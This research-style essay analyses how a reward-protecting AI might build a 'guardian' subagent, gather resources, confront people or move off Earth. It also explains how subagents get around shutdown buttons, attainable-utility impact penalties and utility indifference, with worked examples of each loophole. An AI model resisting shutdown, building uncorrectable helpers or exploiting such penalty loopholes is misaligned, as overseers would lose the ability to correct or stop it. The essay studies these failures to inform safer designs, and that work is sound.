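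This is why Tyler's essay treats helpers as an obstacle to switching an AI off. The machine might shut down as instructed but leave behind many other machines and hired help still working on its original task. Tyler also describes a dilemma for the designer. A machine that cares about what happens after it is switched off has a reason to build helpers to manage the world in its absence, but one that doesn't care has no reason to avoid damage that appears only later, such as pollution from its waste. The core would care, because it will still receive rewards after it stops acting. Tyler thought careful design could avoid most of these risks, partly by having the machine count its helpers as parts of itself.

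A satisficer might also choose a milder approach. One commenter suggested that it would make small requests that people were likely to grant, rather than provoke opposition by trying to take over the world. The core might, for example, hire a security firm and pay its own electricity bills on time.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose the core has a 1% chance each year of losing its reward for good if it defends itself. A guardian that works properly would cut this to 0.1%. There is also a chance b each year that the guardian fails badly or turns on the core, ending the reward. These figures are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. If the two dangers are independent, the yearly risk with a guardian is

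1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − b)

which is close to 0.1% + b when b is small.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk | Average time until the reward ends |
|---|---|---|
| Core defends itself | 1% | 100 years |
| Guardian, b = 0.5% | about 0.6% | about 167 years |
| Guardian, b = 1% | about 1.1% | about 91 years |

The core should delegate when b, the guardian's yearly chance of failure, is 0.5%, and defend itself when b is 1%. The two options are equally good when b is about 0.9%, because a failure rate that high cancels the guardian's advantage of being ten times better than the core at stopping outside threats. If the core could keep its risk down to 0.1% by itself, no guardian of this kind would be worth building.

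A satisficer would make the same calculation but might stop sooner. If it accepted a yearly risk of 1%, it wouldn't need a guardian. If its limit was 0.5%, it would need a guardian with b below about 0.4%, and it could accept the first design that qualified, even if a safer one was available.

The answer is very different if the danger comes all at once. Suppose a guardian either turns on the core as soon as it takes over or stays loyal forever, and b is now the chance that it turns. A loyal guardian would keep the reward going for about 1,000 years on average, compared with 100 years if the core defended itself. A core that counted every future year equally would delegate as long as b was below about 90%. With b at 5%, delegating would be worthwhile if the core cared about more than roughly the next ten years. Patience therefore makes the core more willing to take a large risk once, but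 not more willing to take the same risk every year. The kind and size of the risk depend on how far the core can trust what it builds.

### How readily today's agents delegate

Current AI agents can start subagents because developers have given them tools to do so. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examines the source code of coding agents, found five that can. In one of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI, the model decides when to start a subagent, what task to give it and when to collect the result. A depth limit keeps subagents from endlessly starting their own. Users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can also define a specialist subagent in advance, such as a security reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Claude then delegates to the specialist without being asked whenever a task matches its description.

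In their main experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave agents the same file-review tasks with instructions that neither required nor ruled out subagents. The agents differed widely in how often they used them:

| Model | Runs in which it started subagents |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 of 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 of 100 |
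| Claude Fable 5 | 44 of 100 |
| Grok-4.6 | 5 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 100 |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 40 |

The zero for Opus 5 may be weak evidence about the model itself, because Smyth and colleagues used version 2.1.219 of Claude Code. According to a user's bug report that the study cites, that version tells Opus 5 not to start subagents unless the user has requested them. When the researchers' instructions did call for subagents, Opus 5 started them every time.

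In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) found more delegation when they gave models bookkeeping tasks and a different set of tools. Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, about five per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older Qwen model did so in 12–13% of theirs. Fable 5 scored 0.8 points lower than in a simpler setup without subagents. Of the eight models compared, only Grok-4.5 improved by a statistically significant amount. Benchek and colleagues conclude that heavy delegation reflects the models' preferences rather than better results. A habit like this could lead an AI to build a guardian even when the expected benefit didn't justify it.

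Both studies are from the summer and early autumn of 2026, and newer models may behave differently. The subagents in them were also far more limited than a guardian would be. In the accounting tests, they could read files but not change anything. If the main agent ran out of its token budget, the software cancelled any subagents still running, whereas a guardian would have to keep working after the core had stopped.

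## How a mandate to remove threats leads to gathering resources

Once the core is inactive, the guardian has to work from its mandate, meaning the goal and limits the core gave it at the start. Small differences in the mandate's wording could determine whether the guardian hires two night guards or takes over the regional power grid.

### Four wordings of the same task

The core might give the guardian any one of these instructions:

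- repel attacks on this building
- keep the yearly risk of losing the reward below 0.1%
- minimise the risk of losing the reward this year
- minimise the risk of ever losing the reward.

Suppose the guardian's neighbours include a rival AI that wants the same chips and electricity, a state with an army and the legal power to close data centres, and people with no hostile intent, such as power company planners who want to retire the line that feeds the building. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this case, so the table is an inference from the wordings.

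| Mandate | Rival AI | Armed state | People with no hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repel attacks | Ignores it until it attacks | Ignores it until soldiers or hackers arrive | Leaves them alone, even if they cut the power |
| Keep yearly risk below 0.1% | Bargains with it or blocks it, if it pushes the risk over the limit | Settles for any arrangement that keeps the risk under the limit | Buys generators, then stops |
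| Minimise this year's risk | Disables it if that makes this year safer | Avoids a war, if fighting is the greater danger this year | Takes their electricity if a larger reserve helps at all |
| Minimise the risk for ever | Disables it early and tries to prevent others like it | Disarms it, if a safer future justifies the danger of a war | Competes with them for energy, and watches for anyone who might build a rival |

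The order to repel attacks would trouble the neighbours least, but it would protect the reward poorly. Retiring a power line isn't an attack, so the guardian could let the power be cut off without disobeying its mandate. A core that foresaw this would want wording that covered every way of losing the reward, including accidents and other people's ordinary activities.

A risk limit covers all of these and still lets the guardian stop, provided it can reach the limit. If ageing chips and earthquakes cause an unavoidable risk of 0.2% a year, the guardian will never reach the 0.1% limit and may never stop trying. It also has to estimate the risk, which can't be observed directly. If it must be 99% sure that the risk is under the limit, it will keep building after its best estimate has fallen below 0.1%.

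The two minimising mandates have no stopping point, and they differ in how far ahead the guardian looks. Suppose a war with the state would raise this year's risk from 0.1% to 2%, then cut the risk in every later year from 0.1% to 0.01%. A guardian minimising this year's risk would avoid the war, but one minimising the risk for ever would fight it, because the reductions of 0.09 percentage points a year would outweigh the extra 1.9 points after about 21 years. The second guardian would also have a reason to stop people from building new AIs, even people who had never heard of the core, because one of those AIs might threaten the reward a century later.

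### The argument from energy

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an agent that takes control of what its camera sees, like the one in their magic-box example, would always have a use for more energy. The agent's goal is to keep a 1 in front of the camera at every future moment, but it can't be completely certain of success because an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human might damage the camera. More energy can always make one of these a little less likely, so the agent would end up competing with people for all the usable energy on Earth. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, gives a short version of the argument.

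Cohen, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the result as an "ever-more-secure fortress". The agent would never stop strengthening it, which would leave people no energy to grow food.

This argument holds even if no one threatens the agent. A farmer who had never heard of the agent would still be using energy that could go into the fortress. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for the general pattern of an AI turning most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

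The argument explicitly assumes that an agent can gain that much power and that it can beat people in a direct contest. Cohen and his co-authors describe an agent protecting its own reward, but their reasoning also applies to a guardian that minimises the risk for ever, because that guardian is trying to lower the same probability. It doesn't apply to a guardian that only repels attacks, and it applies to one with a risk limit only while the risk is above that limit.

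The claim that more energy can always help is harder to defend. A bigger defence has more parts that can fail and more people who object to it. If another solar farm would cut the risk from comets by one in a billion, but add a two-in-a-billion chance of a fire that reaches the data centre, building it would make the reward less safe. Cohen's own view that an AI almost certain of its reward would avoid untried actions also weakens the claim. Some uses of energy, such as running spare equipment in distant places, would probably keep helping for a very long time. That is enough to predict a lot of expansion, but not to show that the guardian would want all available energy.

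The Conversation article suggests governments could perhaps ban AIs that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include humans. Cohen and colleagues also discuss myopia, or building an AI to care only about the near future, but they have concerns about this and the other remedies they consider. A core could make its guardian myopic by telling it to minimise only this year's risk, but a core that cared about its reward centuries from now would have little reason to do so.

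### How much would be enough?

A simple model shows what could make a guardian stop. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. Let R be the number of units of resources the guardian gathers, and suppose it chooses R to minimise

remaining yearly risk + c × R

The penalty c is how much each unit counts against the guardian under its mandate, measured on the same scale as risk. When c is 10^−5, another unit is worth taking only if it lowers the yearly risk by more than 1 in 100,000. The guardian therefore stops when the next unit would lower the yearly risk by only c.

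Without any resources, the risk is 1% a year. It might then fall quickly, with each unit removing about a tenth of whatever risk is left:

risk = 0.01 × e^(−0.1R), so the guardian stops at R = 10 × ln(0.001 / c)

Or it might fall slowly, so that once the guardian has a large stock it must double that stock to halve the risk:

risk = 0.01 / (1 + R), so the guardian stops at R = √(0.01 / c) − 1

| Cost per unit | Units gathered if risk falls quickly | Units gathered if risk falls slowly |
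|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | about 46 | about 31 |
| 10^−8 | about 115 | 999 |
| 0 | never stops | never stops |

Making resources a thousand times cheaper multiplies the guardian's holdings by 2.5 if the risk falls quickly, and by more than 30 if it falls slowly. With no cost at all, the guardian keeps going in both cases. After 300 units in the quick case, the remaining risk is about one in a quadrillion, but the next unit still lowers it, and nothing in the mandate counts against taking it. How far a guardian expands therefore depends on what its mandate charges for resources and on how fast their usefulness declines. (Selection among competing guardians could also favour growth, whatever their mandates were.)

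A longer time horizon has the same effect as a lower cost per unit of resources. A unit that costs 10^−5 once and lasts a thousand years lowers the risk in every one of those years, so its cost per year is 10^−8. In the slow case, a guardian that counted all thousand years would gather 999 units, while one that counted only the current year would stop at 31.

In the model, the resources the guardian needs also depend heavily on the risk limit the core picks. A limit of 0.1% a year takes 23 units in the quick case and 9 in the slow one. A limit of one in a million takes 92 units in the quick case and 9,999 in the slow one. A cautious core could easily pick the stricter limit without realising how many resources the guardian would need to meet it.

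Protecting the reward for ever is even more demanding. If the yearly risk settles at any level above zero, the reward will certainly end at some point. Even at 0.01% a year, it lasts 10,000 years on average. The reward has a real chance of lasting for ever only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year and 0.01/t² in year t, the chance that the reward never ends is about 98.4%. By year 1,000 the risk must fall to one in 100 million, which takes 138 units in the quick case and 999,999 in the slow one. So even a guardian that would accept a 1.6% chance of eventual failure has to keep growing.

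The core could write a penalty for taking resources into the mandate, but it has little reason to, because it has no other use for the resources its guardian would leave alone. A penalty could also come from outside. If each extra unit adds a small chance that somebody attacks the data centre in alarm, that chance has the same effect as c in the model. When it is 10^−5, a guardian whose mandate includes no penalty still stops at 46 units in the quick case, because a 47th would add more risk of attack than it would remove from other threats.

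### Defences that look like threats

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why one side's precautions alarm the other. Bars on a householder's windows threaten only burglars, but many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis, a political scientist, calls this the security dilemma. Britain, for instance, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

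In the data centre's case, the guardian might take over the local substation so that nobody could cut the power. The substation also supplies a city, and the government now sees that an AI outside its control can black the city out. It sends engineers with orders to disconnect the building if necessary. By taking over the substation, the guardian has created a real threat where there may have been none before.

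Knowing that the core wants only to be left in peace might not reassure anyone. Jervis gives the example of France in 1799, whose government wanted only to keep what it had but believed it could do so only by attacking to break up the coalition against it. France's neighbours therefore faced an attack despite its modest aims.

Expansion can also lead to further expansion. In Jervis's account, states try to control the areas on their borders, and then have to protect what they have acquired. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India. A guardian might build a solar farm to supply the data centre, then need a factory for replacement panels, then a port to supply the factory. Each step would protect the reward, but the guardian would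 control more territory and encounter more people with reasons to object.

Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. States that want only to keep what they have will behave like aggressors if both conditions hold, but can protect themselves without frightening one another if neither does. A guardian could therefore cause less alarm by relying on thick walls, buried cables and spare generators than by finding flaws in other people's software, since the knowledge needed to block an attack through a flaw can also help someone carry one out.

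Jervis observes that the more a state values security above everything else, the more sensitive it is to minimal threats and the more arms it wants. Most states also have schools and roads to pay for, which limits how much security they buy. A guardian told to minimise risk, with no penalty for using resources, has no competing use for them.

### When the guardian is stronger than everyone else

The security dilemma can make a guardian less safe only if its neighbours can act on their fears, and their best chance to act may come while it is still growing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a game in which State A is about to gain a decisive advantage over State B by developing powerful AI. State A wants to show that it won't use this advantage to violate B's sovereignty. State B must decide whether to start a preventive conflict before A gains the advantage, without knowing whether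 A will hold back. A growing guardian would be in A's position, and its promises would be just as hard to check.

In *Unipolarity* (2012), Jervis later examined what happens once one country dominates all the others, with the United States as the main example. Such a power is likely to be hard to restrain, even if its intentions are benign. According to *Unipolarity*, no other state or plausible coalition can threaten its core security, and standard balance-of-power reasoning doesn't imply that a coalition will form against it, but it may still try to expand.

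If nothing anyone else did could affect the core, the guardian would face no security dilemma, because frightening others would not make it less safe. Great strength doesn't guarantee that level of security. A small group might find a flaw in the software that issues the reward and exploit it without an army. A rival AI might catch up, or the guardian might still buy its chips from a company whose workers could refuse to supply it. In any of these situations, alarming people would be dangerous even for a guardian that could win a war against them.

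The danger of provoking people is also one of the few things that could stop a guardian from gathering more resources. If it becomes strong enough to ignore their reaction, and its mandate includes no cost for resources, the bottom row of the resource model applies again. In 1978, Jervis made a similar point about states, writing that one that becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than the rest leaves them with "few hostages for its good behavior".

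### When an AI gains by confronting people

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI would gain from seizing control. The AI receives the same reward at every step, which we can set at 1. While people are in charge, they have a probability p of shutting it down permanently at each step. The AI can end this danger permanently by confronting them. Confrontation always succeeds, but the AI receives no reward during that step and incurs a one-time penalty C.

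With discount factor γ, cooperating is worth 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)), and confronting is worth γ / (1 − γ) − C. The AI should therefore confront people if C is below

C* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

| Discount factor γ | Shutdown risk per step p | Highest cost worth paying C* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | about 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | about −0.33 |

The patient AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% risk. The impatient one faces a 50% risk at every step, but wouldn't fight it even if that meant giving up only the reward from the step it took. The core, with γ at 0.9999 and a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, would give up to about 9,090 steps' worth, though an endless undisturbed future is worth only 10,000 to it.

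Saklakov's assumption that the AI always wins makes fighting look better than it might be. If losing instead ends the reward, and there is no other downside, the AI with γ at 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk would need about a 51% chance of winning before it fought. The core would need only about 9%, because it expects to lose most of its future reward anyway if it does nothing. Patience can therefore make an AI accept very poor odds if it sees no other way to reduce its risk.

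Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, and both sides know this, people have a reason to shut it down first, and the AI has no reason to cooperate while it waits. Peace can be stable only if fighting would leave the AI worse off. People also have to believe this, or they might attack an AI that had no reason to fight. Saklakov warns that working out a complex AI's real incentives could take an impractical amount of computation. With several AIs, peace may be even less stable, because one might attack people to get ahead of another.

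The result changes if people cannot stop the guardian. When p is zero, C* is −1 whatever the discount factor, so confronting people would only waste one step's reward. With γ at 0.9999, the core also wouldn't give up one step's reward to remove a shutdown risk of less than about one in 100 million per step.

A guardian might be less tolerant than the core. If its mandate is to minimise the risk for ever, it ignores the reward the core misses along the way, so it could start a fight that the core would have considered a waste of time. Saklakov's model also leaves out competition for energy, which could give even a guardian that feared nobody a reason to take what people were using.

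### Expanding somewhere else

An AI might have less reason to fear shutdown or compete for energy away from Earth. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that discussions of AI takeover usually treat Earth as the only place where an AI could become secure. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and there is far more energy and material beyond Earth than on it. An AI could cooperate with people while it set up an industrial base elsewhere, then gradually depend on them less. Potapov uses Mars as an example and thinks such a project might take several decades to a century.

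Potapov relates this plan to the terms in Saklakov's model. The chance of shutdown, p, would fall as the AI moved its computers and power supply out of people's reach. The cost of confrontation, C, would be high early on, because a war would cut the AI off from factories it still needed. Cooperation would also bring more reward at each step. A patient AI might therefore prefer to wait, although in Saklakov's model patience makes an AI more willing to fight.

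The point about extra reward doesn't apply to the core, which already receives the maximum. The other two points do, but they depend on timing, because independence lowers both the risk of shutdown and the cost of a fight. With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, the threshold C* is 48.75, so an AI that expected a fight to cost 60 would cooperate. If p has halved by the middle of the project, C* is about 32. The AI still cooperates if a fight would cost 40, but attacks if it has become self-sufficient enough that a fight would cost only 20. Potapov's argument is qualitative and doesn't establish whether the risk of shutdown or the cost of a fight would fall faster.

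People would also have to cooperate. A government watching an AI build rockets and robot factories might fear what it would do once it no longer needed anyone, and the early years would be the best time to stop it. Potapov accepts that neither side may be able to make a believable promise. Potapov expects leaving Earth to prolong cooperation, giving people more time to improve their oversight of the AI, but doesn't claim it would solve alignment.

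A factory on Mars does little to protect a core housed in a building on Earth. The guardian would have to move the core and its reward channel, and the journey might be the greatest danger they ever faced. The guardian would probably refuse to launch if it were minimising only this year's risk, but it might accept the danger if it were minimising risk over all future time.

Once the guardian had settled on Mars, its treatment of Earth would still depend on its mandate. If it had 999 units of resources and the risk fell slowly as it gained more, one more unit taken from Earth would lower the yearly risk by about one in 100 million. A guardian required only to keep the risk within 0.1% a year would have no use for that unit. One required to minimise the risk indefinitely would have reason to take it, unless taking it was more dangerous than going without. It might also keep watching Earth for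 anyone building another AI that could reach Mars.

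## Why limits on an AI may not bind the subagents it builds

Designers who feared a guardian like this might try to prevent one by limiting the core. Suppose the limits work, so the core lets people switch it off, draws no more than one megawatt of electricity, and does nothing outside its data centre except send messages. It could still write a program, rent a server by email and start the program there. That program would have no off switch and could use as much electricity as it could pay for, yet the core would have kept to all its limits.

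### Switching off an AI that has already delegated

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong says the central failure of many ideas for controlling an AI is that they may not bind the subagents it creates. Fitting an off button is trivial, and he thinks designers can motivate an AI to let people press it. But if the AI has already created subagents to carry out its task, turning off the original achieves little.

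The same thing happens with other limits. If a designer tells an AI to reach a goal within a set number of computer cycles, the AI can spend those cycles building a subagent that has the same goal but no such limit. An AI confined to a box, where it can only answer questions, can stay there while it arranges for an unboxed copy. Armstrong argues that subagents that want the same thing as an AI will usually help it, whatever that is. Once they exist, the AI has no reason to shut them down, even if it is willing to be shut down itself.

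One commenter thought that subagents would be much less dangerous without their controller, provided they weren't superintelligent. The reply was that a restricted AI would do best to build a superintelligence with its own motives and none of its restrictions. Another commenter pointed out that people are powerful but very bad at making minds that share their goals, so an AI without access to its own source code might be bad at it too. Denying it that access might help for a while, but a world that had built one advanced AI would contain plenty of tools for building others.

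A case very similar to the core one came up in a separate online discussion of an off-switch design. One participant suggested that the AI's best plan might be to build a subagent to keep anyone from interfering while the AI itself "goes to sleep".

### What counts as a subagent?

The obvious remedy is to forbid subagents, but that requires defining what a subagent is. Armstrong asks whether a corporation would count, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a slow computer. If the definition leaves out some kind of subagent, the AI has a reason to build that kind.

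Armstrong's best attempt defines subagents as intelligences that plan and react to events. They would, for example, divert a meteor that was about to hit Earth, so a world containing them would be less sensitive to such accidents. An AI could get round this definition by programming its subagents not to react in the ways it describes. It could also exploit stranger cases, such as one Armstrong imagines in which an alien on an asteroid will reorganise the solar system if, and only if, it detects no subagent on Earth. The absence of subagents would then have an enormous effect, and a test based on effects would give the wrong answer.

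Armstrong also tried measuring how much information a helper processes. In one example, an AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the rest. The AI is about to be put to sleep, so it programs a robot to choose. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to an announcement of the right door always succeeds, and the difference indicates how much thinking the robot does. Armstrong then adds a human guard. A robot that negotiates with the guard has to process a lot of information, but a robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, so the most dangerous robot would score lowest on this part of the test. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some further idea.

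He was more hopeful about making an AI want to leave no detectable trace of its existence, since a surviving subagent would be a trace. This would rule out a guardian for the core unless the guardian could hide from whatever test the designers used.

### Penalising a gain in power

Designers could avoid defining subagents by limiting how much an AI changes the world, whatever means it uses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty of this kind, called attainable utility preservation. It relies on the fact that power is useful for many different goals. An AI that takes over a factory can suddenly achieve many things it couldn't before, and one that breaks the factory's machines can achieve fewer. The designers therefore choose a set of auxiliary goals, which the AI isn't supposed to pursue, and penalise any action that changes how well it could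 pursue them:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the AI could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The vertical bars make gains and losses count equally, and Σ adds up the changes across all the auxiliary goals. The AI then maximises

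R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the AI's real task. SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so dividing by it expresses the change as a fraction of what the AI could already do. The designers choose λ, and a higher value makes the AI more cautious.

Penalising gains in what an AI can achieve can help stop it from avoiding shutdown, even though people would usually like an AI to become more capable. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that expects to be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would greatly increase what it could achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would leave it free to hide.

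Turner and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where an agent might, for instance, push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out again. The auxiliary goals were random and unrelated to crates, yet as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The basic version failed when the agent could disable its own off switch, because the penalty compares only one step of action with one step of inaction. If shutdown is two steps away and the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, then with the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when it should be 250. The researchers suggested comparing the consequences several steps ahead.

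### How a subagent avoids the penalty

In 2020, Armstrong illustrated a loophole with a robot in a long corridor. In *Appendix*, the robot's task is to get a robot onto a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on. The designers want to prevent this, so they add an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that can be reached only by teleporting.

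In this illustration, the robot starts two moves from a teleporter and needs one more move to jump to the red button. Reaching the button is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the robot's measured ability is 0.9 raised to the number of moves it would need.

| Robot's next action | Moves needed, including this one | Measured ability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 0.656 | 0 |
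| Move along the corridor, staying two moves from a teleporter | 4 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Step towards the teleporter | 3 | 0.729 | 0.073 |
| Step away from the teleporter | 5 | 0.590 | 0.066 |
| Add a part to a second robot | 4 | 0.656 | 0 |

Dividing 0.073 by SCALE gives about 0.11. If λ is 10, one step towards the teleporter incurs a penalty of 1.1, which is more than the blue button's reward if that reward is 1. The robot therefore zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter, and the penalty seems to have worked.

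But suppose there are spare parts nearby. Building a second robot takes time, just as doing nothing does, and the builder's own walk to the teleporter is still its quickest way to the red button. Its measured ability hasn't changed, so it incurs no penalty. Once the second robot is finished, the builder does nothing forever, so the formula compares doing nothing with doing nothing and always gives zero. Meanwhile, the second robot walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. This is worthwhile whenever walking there would take at least three turns longer than building the robot.

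In a longer argument, *In theory* extends the loophole to any set of auxiliary goals. Roughly, the builder programs its subagent to dismantle itself if the builder starts pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, and otherwise to work on the real task. Each Qᵢ measures what the builder could achieve if it switched to goal i. If it did switch, the subagent would be gone, leaving the builder exactly as able as before. The builder never actually switches, so the subagent survives.

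Armstrong thought the weakest part of his case was the claim that an AI could always carry out each step of the construction without triggering the penalty. A half-built machine that its builder could still reprogram might count as extra power. He suggested designing the program first and then building the machine around it.

The builder also has to give up some control over the subagent. If the robot in the corridor could order its helper onto the red button, its measured ability would rise, because giving that order would be one of the things it could do. The penalty therefore favours a subagent that its builder can't fully command, which would make it harder for the core to trust a guardian.

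### Which parts of the penalty survived

The result depends on what the AI's actions are compared with. Turner and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing for a single step. They avoided the main alternative, which compares the present world with one in which the AI had never acted, because it could lead an AI to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect its reward and then put the vase back, so that the world again matched the one in which it had never acted.

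But the alternative does restrict subagents more, because doing nothing no longer sets the penalty to zero. The subagent has to keep its builder's measured ability close to the original level, which it can do by helping or hindering the builder. If the builder would score 0.8 on an auxiliary goal with full help and 0.3 with full obstruction, a subagent committed to helping about 71% of the time would keep the score at 0.656. The subagent also can't achieve the auxiliary goal itself. If the red button lay across the only path, the subagent would have to avoid it, because reaching it would raise the builder's score to 1.

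Armstrong was surprised to find that a rule against *losing* power survived this comparison. Suppose a robot has the only set of legs. If it gave them to an independent helper, it could no longer reach the red button and would be penalized for the loss. It could hand them over without penalty only if the helper stayed ready to go to the button on command. Designers would need the other half of the penalty, which limits gains in power, against a guardian that was taking over power stations. That half mostly failed, since a subagent could become powerful as long as it didn't use that power to change the auxiliary scores.

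In the comments on *Appendix*, Turner agreed that an agent could make its measured power differ from its real power, and called this the main open problem for impact penalties. He then proposed a version of the penalty that uses the AI's own task as the auxiliary goal and penalises only gains. Because an AI builds a powerful subagent to get better at its task, this version should penalise it for doing so.

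Armstrong and another researcher found a way around this too. The subagent is programmed to waste a turn if the builder finishes it on schedule, but not if the builder pauses and finishes it one turn late. Building and pausing then have the same expected result, so the formula measures no gain at any step. Armstrong thought the underlying problem was that an AI can restrict its own future actions, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, and that subagents were only the clearest example. He hoped the method could be made to work for superintelligent systems but expected that it wouldn't. Turner expected further design changes to solve the problem, since such changes had solved earlier ones.

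Another commenter suggested counting what other agents could achieve as well as what the AI could. But the formula can't distinguish a subagent from a person, so an AI might then have a reason to stop people from getting better at things.

More recent work has focused on other weaknesses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method needs the best possible plan for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and offers no guarantee about how often things go wrong. Its own method adjusts λ while the agent is running to keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes below a chosen level. That could help with a guardian only if someone kept counting the guardian's actions after the agent that built it stopped acting.

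### Keeping a limit and passing it on

An AI is reflectively consistent if it has no reason to remove its own limits. It is reflectively stable if it also has no reason to build other systems that lack those limits. The robot in the corridor is consistent, because it never tries to delete the penalty, but it isn't stable, because it builds a helper that the penalty barely affects.

The discussion of the sleeping AI concerned a design with the same fault. The AI gained utility by doing its ordinary task if the answer to a calculation was zero, and by switching itself off otherwise. If it is 99% sure that the answer isn't zero, it builds a subagent to do the task in case it is wrong, then switches itself off. One proposed repair was to give no credit for the task if the AI had switched itself off. This removes the incentive for that trick, but the AI may still build subagents at other times.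 The participants agreed that most designs of this type are reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

Armstrong has also described agents that, unlike his satisficers, aren't maximisers and have no general tendency to become maximisers. One example is an AI that scores itself by −(expected number of paperclips − 5)², so its best score comes from an expected number of exactly 5. Becoming a maximiser that would make ten paperclips would score −25, so it stays as it is. This shows that limited aims needn't turn into unlimited ones. Even so, the AI might build a very powerful subagent to make sure that the number came out at exactly 5. Similarly, a core that wanted exactly a 90% chance of keeping its reward could want a guardian strong enough to hold the chance at that level.

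*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows how an off switch that works on an AI can fail to shut down the new systems that AI builds. The paper's authors call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Among other things, they require it to build subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands.

They then examine utility indifference, a method that tries to make an AI not care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. The AI scores its actions with an ordinary utility function, U_N, unless someone presses the button. After that it uses a shutdown function, U_S, plus a compensation for everything it has missed:

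compensation = expected U_N if nobody presses the button − expected U_S if somebody does

The AI will shut down when told to, and it will pay nothing to prevent or cause the button press. But suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the button takes a little extra work, which costs 1 unit of U_N. If they don't obey, and somebody presses the button, U_S falls by 1,000. (The numbers are invented.)

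| Machines | U_N, if nobody presses | U_S, if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The AI does better by building machines that ignore the shutdown button, whether or not anyone presses it. If someone did press it, the AI itself would stop but its machines would keep running. Soares and colleagues prove that the AI does better this way however little it saves and however bad the shutdown would be, because its compensation for being shut down always cancels the damage.

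### Making the helpers stop as well

Tyler proposes putting a machine into a "quiescent state" before switching it off. In this state, its utility depends on not doing anything that used to earn it utility. The machine then has a reason to recall its helpers, since their work counts as its own. It should treat machines it has built as parts of its body and switch them off. It should keep track of outside contractors and tell them to stop, but not switch them off. Tyler adds that people should not let such a machine run for long without stopping it for inspection.

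This goes further than making the core inactive. An inactive core would not reassure anyone worried about its guardian, whereas Tyler's machine would fail at its own goal if a helper kept working.

A critic asked what would count as part of the machine, including whether every piece of code it had written would be a helper and whether it would have to erase ideas it had put into people's heads. The critic also expected that a machine that could predict a change in its goal would delete its information about where its helpers were, so that it couldn't stop them later. Tyler answered that the goal would not change, because the same utility function would have assigned value to stopping from the beginning. Under that function, a helper left running would be a serious failure.

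This answer works if the designers can write such a function, but the question about code and ideas raises Armstrong's problem of definition again. It also depends on the machine still being able to reach its helpers. A guardian that had copied itself to distant servers, or whose builder had given up control to avoid an impact penalty, might not respond to a recall. Tyler's essay acknowledges the opposite danger, that a machine determined to stay off might destroy itself, perhaps with a nuclear bomb.

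### Requiring every new system to be correctable

Soares and colleagues considered but rejected adding a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons. An AI that still wanted such agents would search for something the penalty didn't cover, and they thought it unwise to run that search even if it was likely to fail. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Designers also couldn't make correctable subagents the AI's overriding priority, because the AI might then use vast resources to check repeatedly that it could be shut down.

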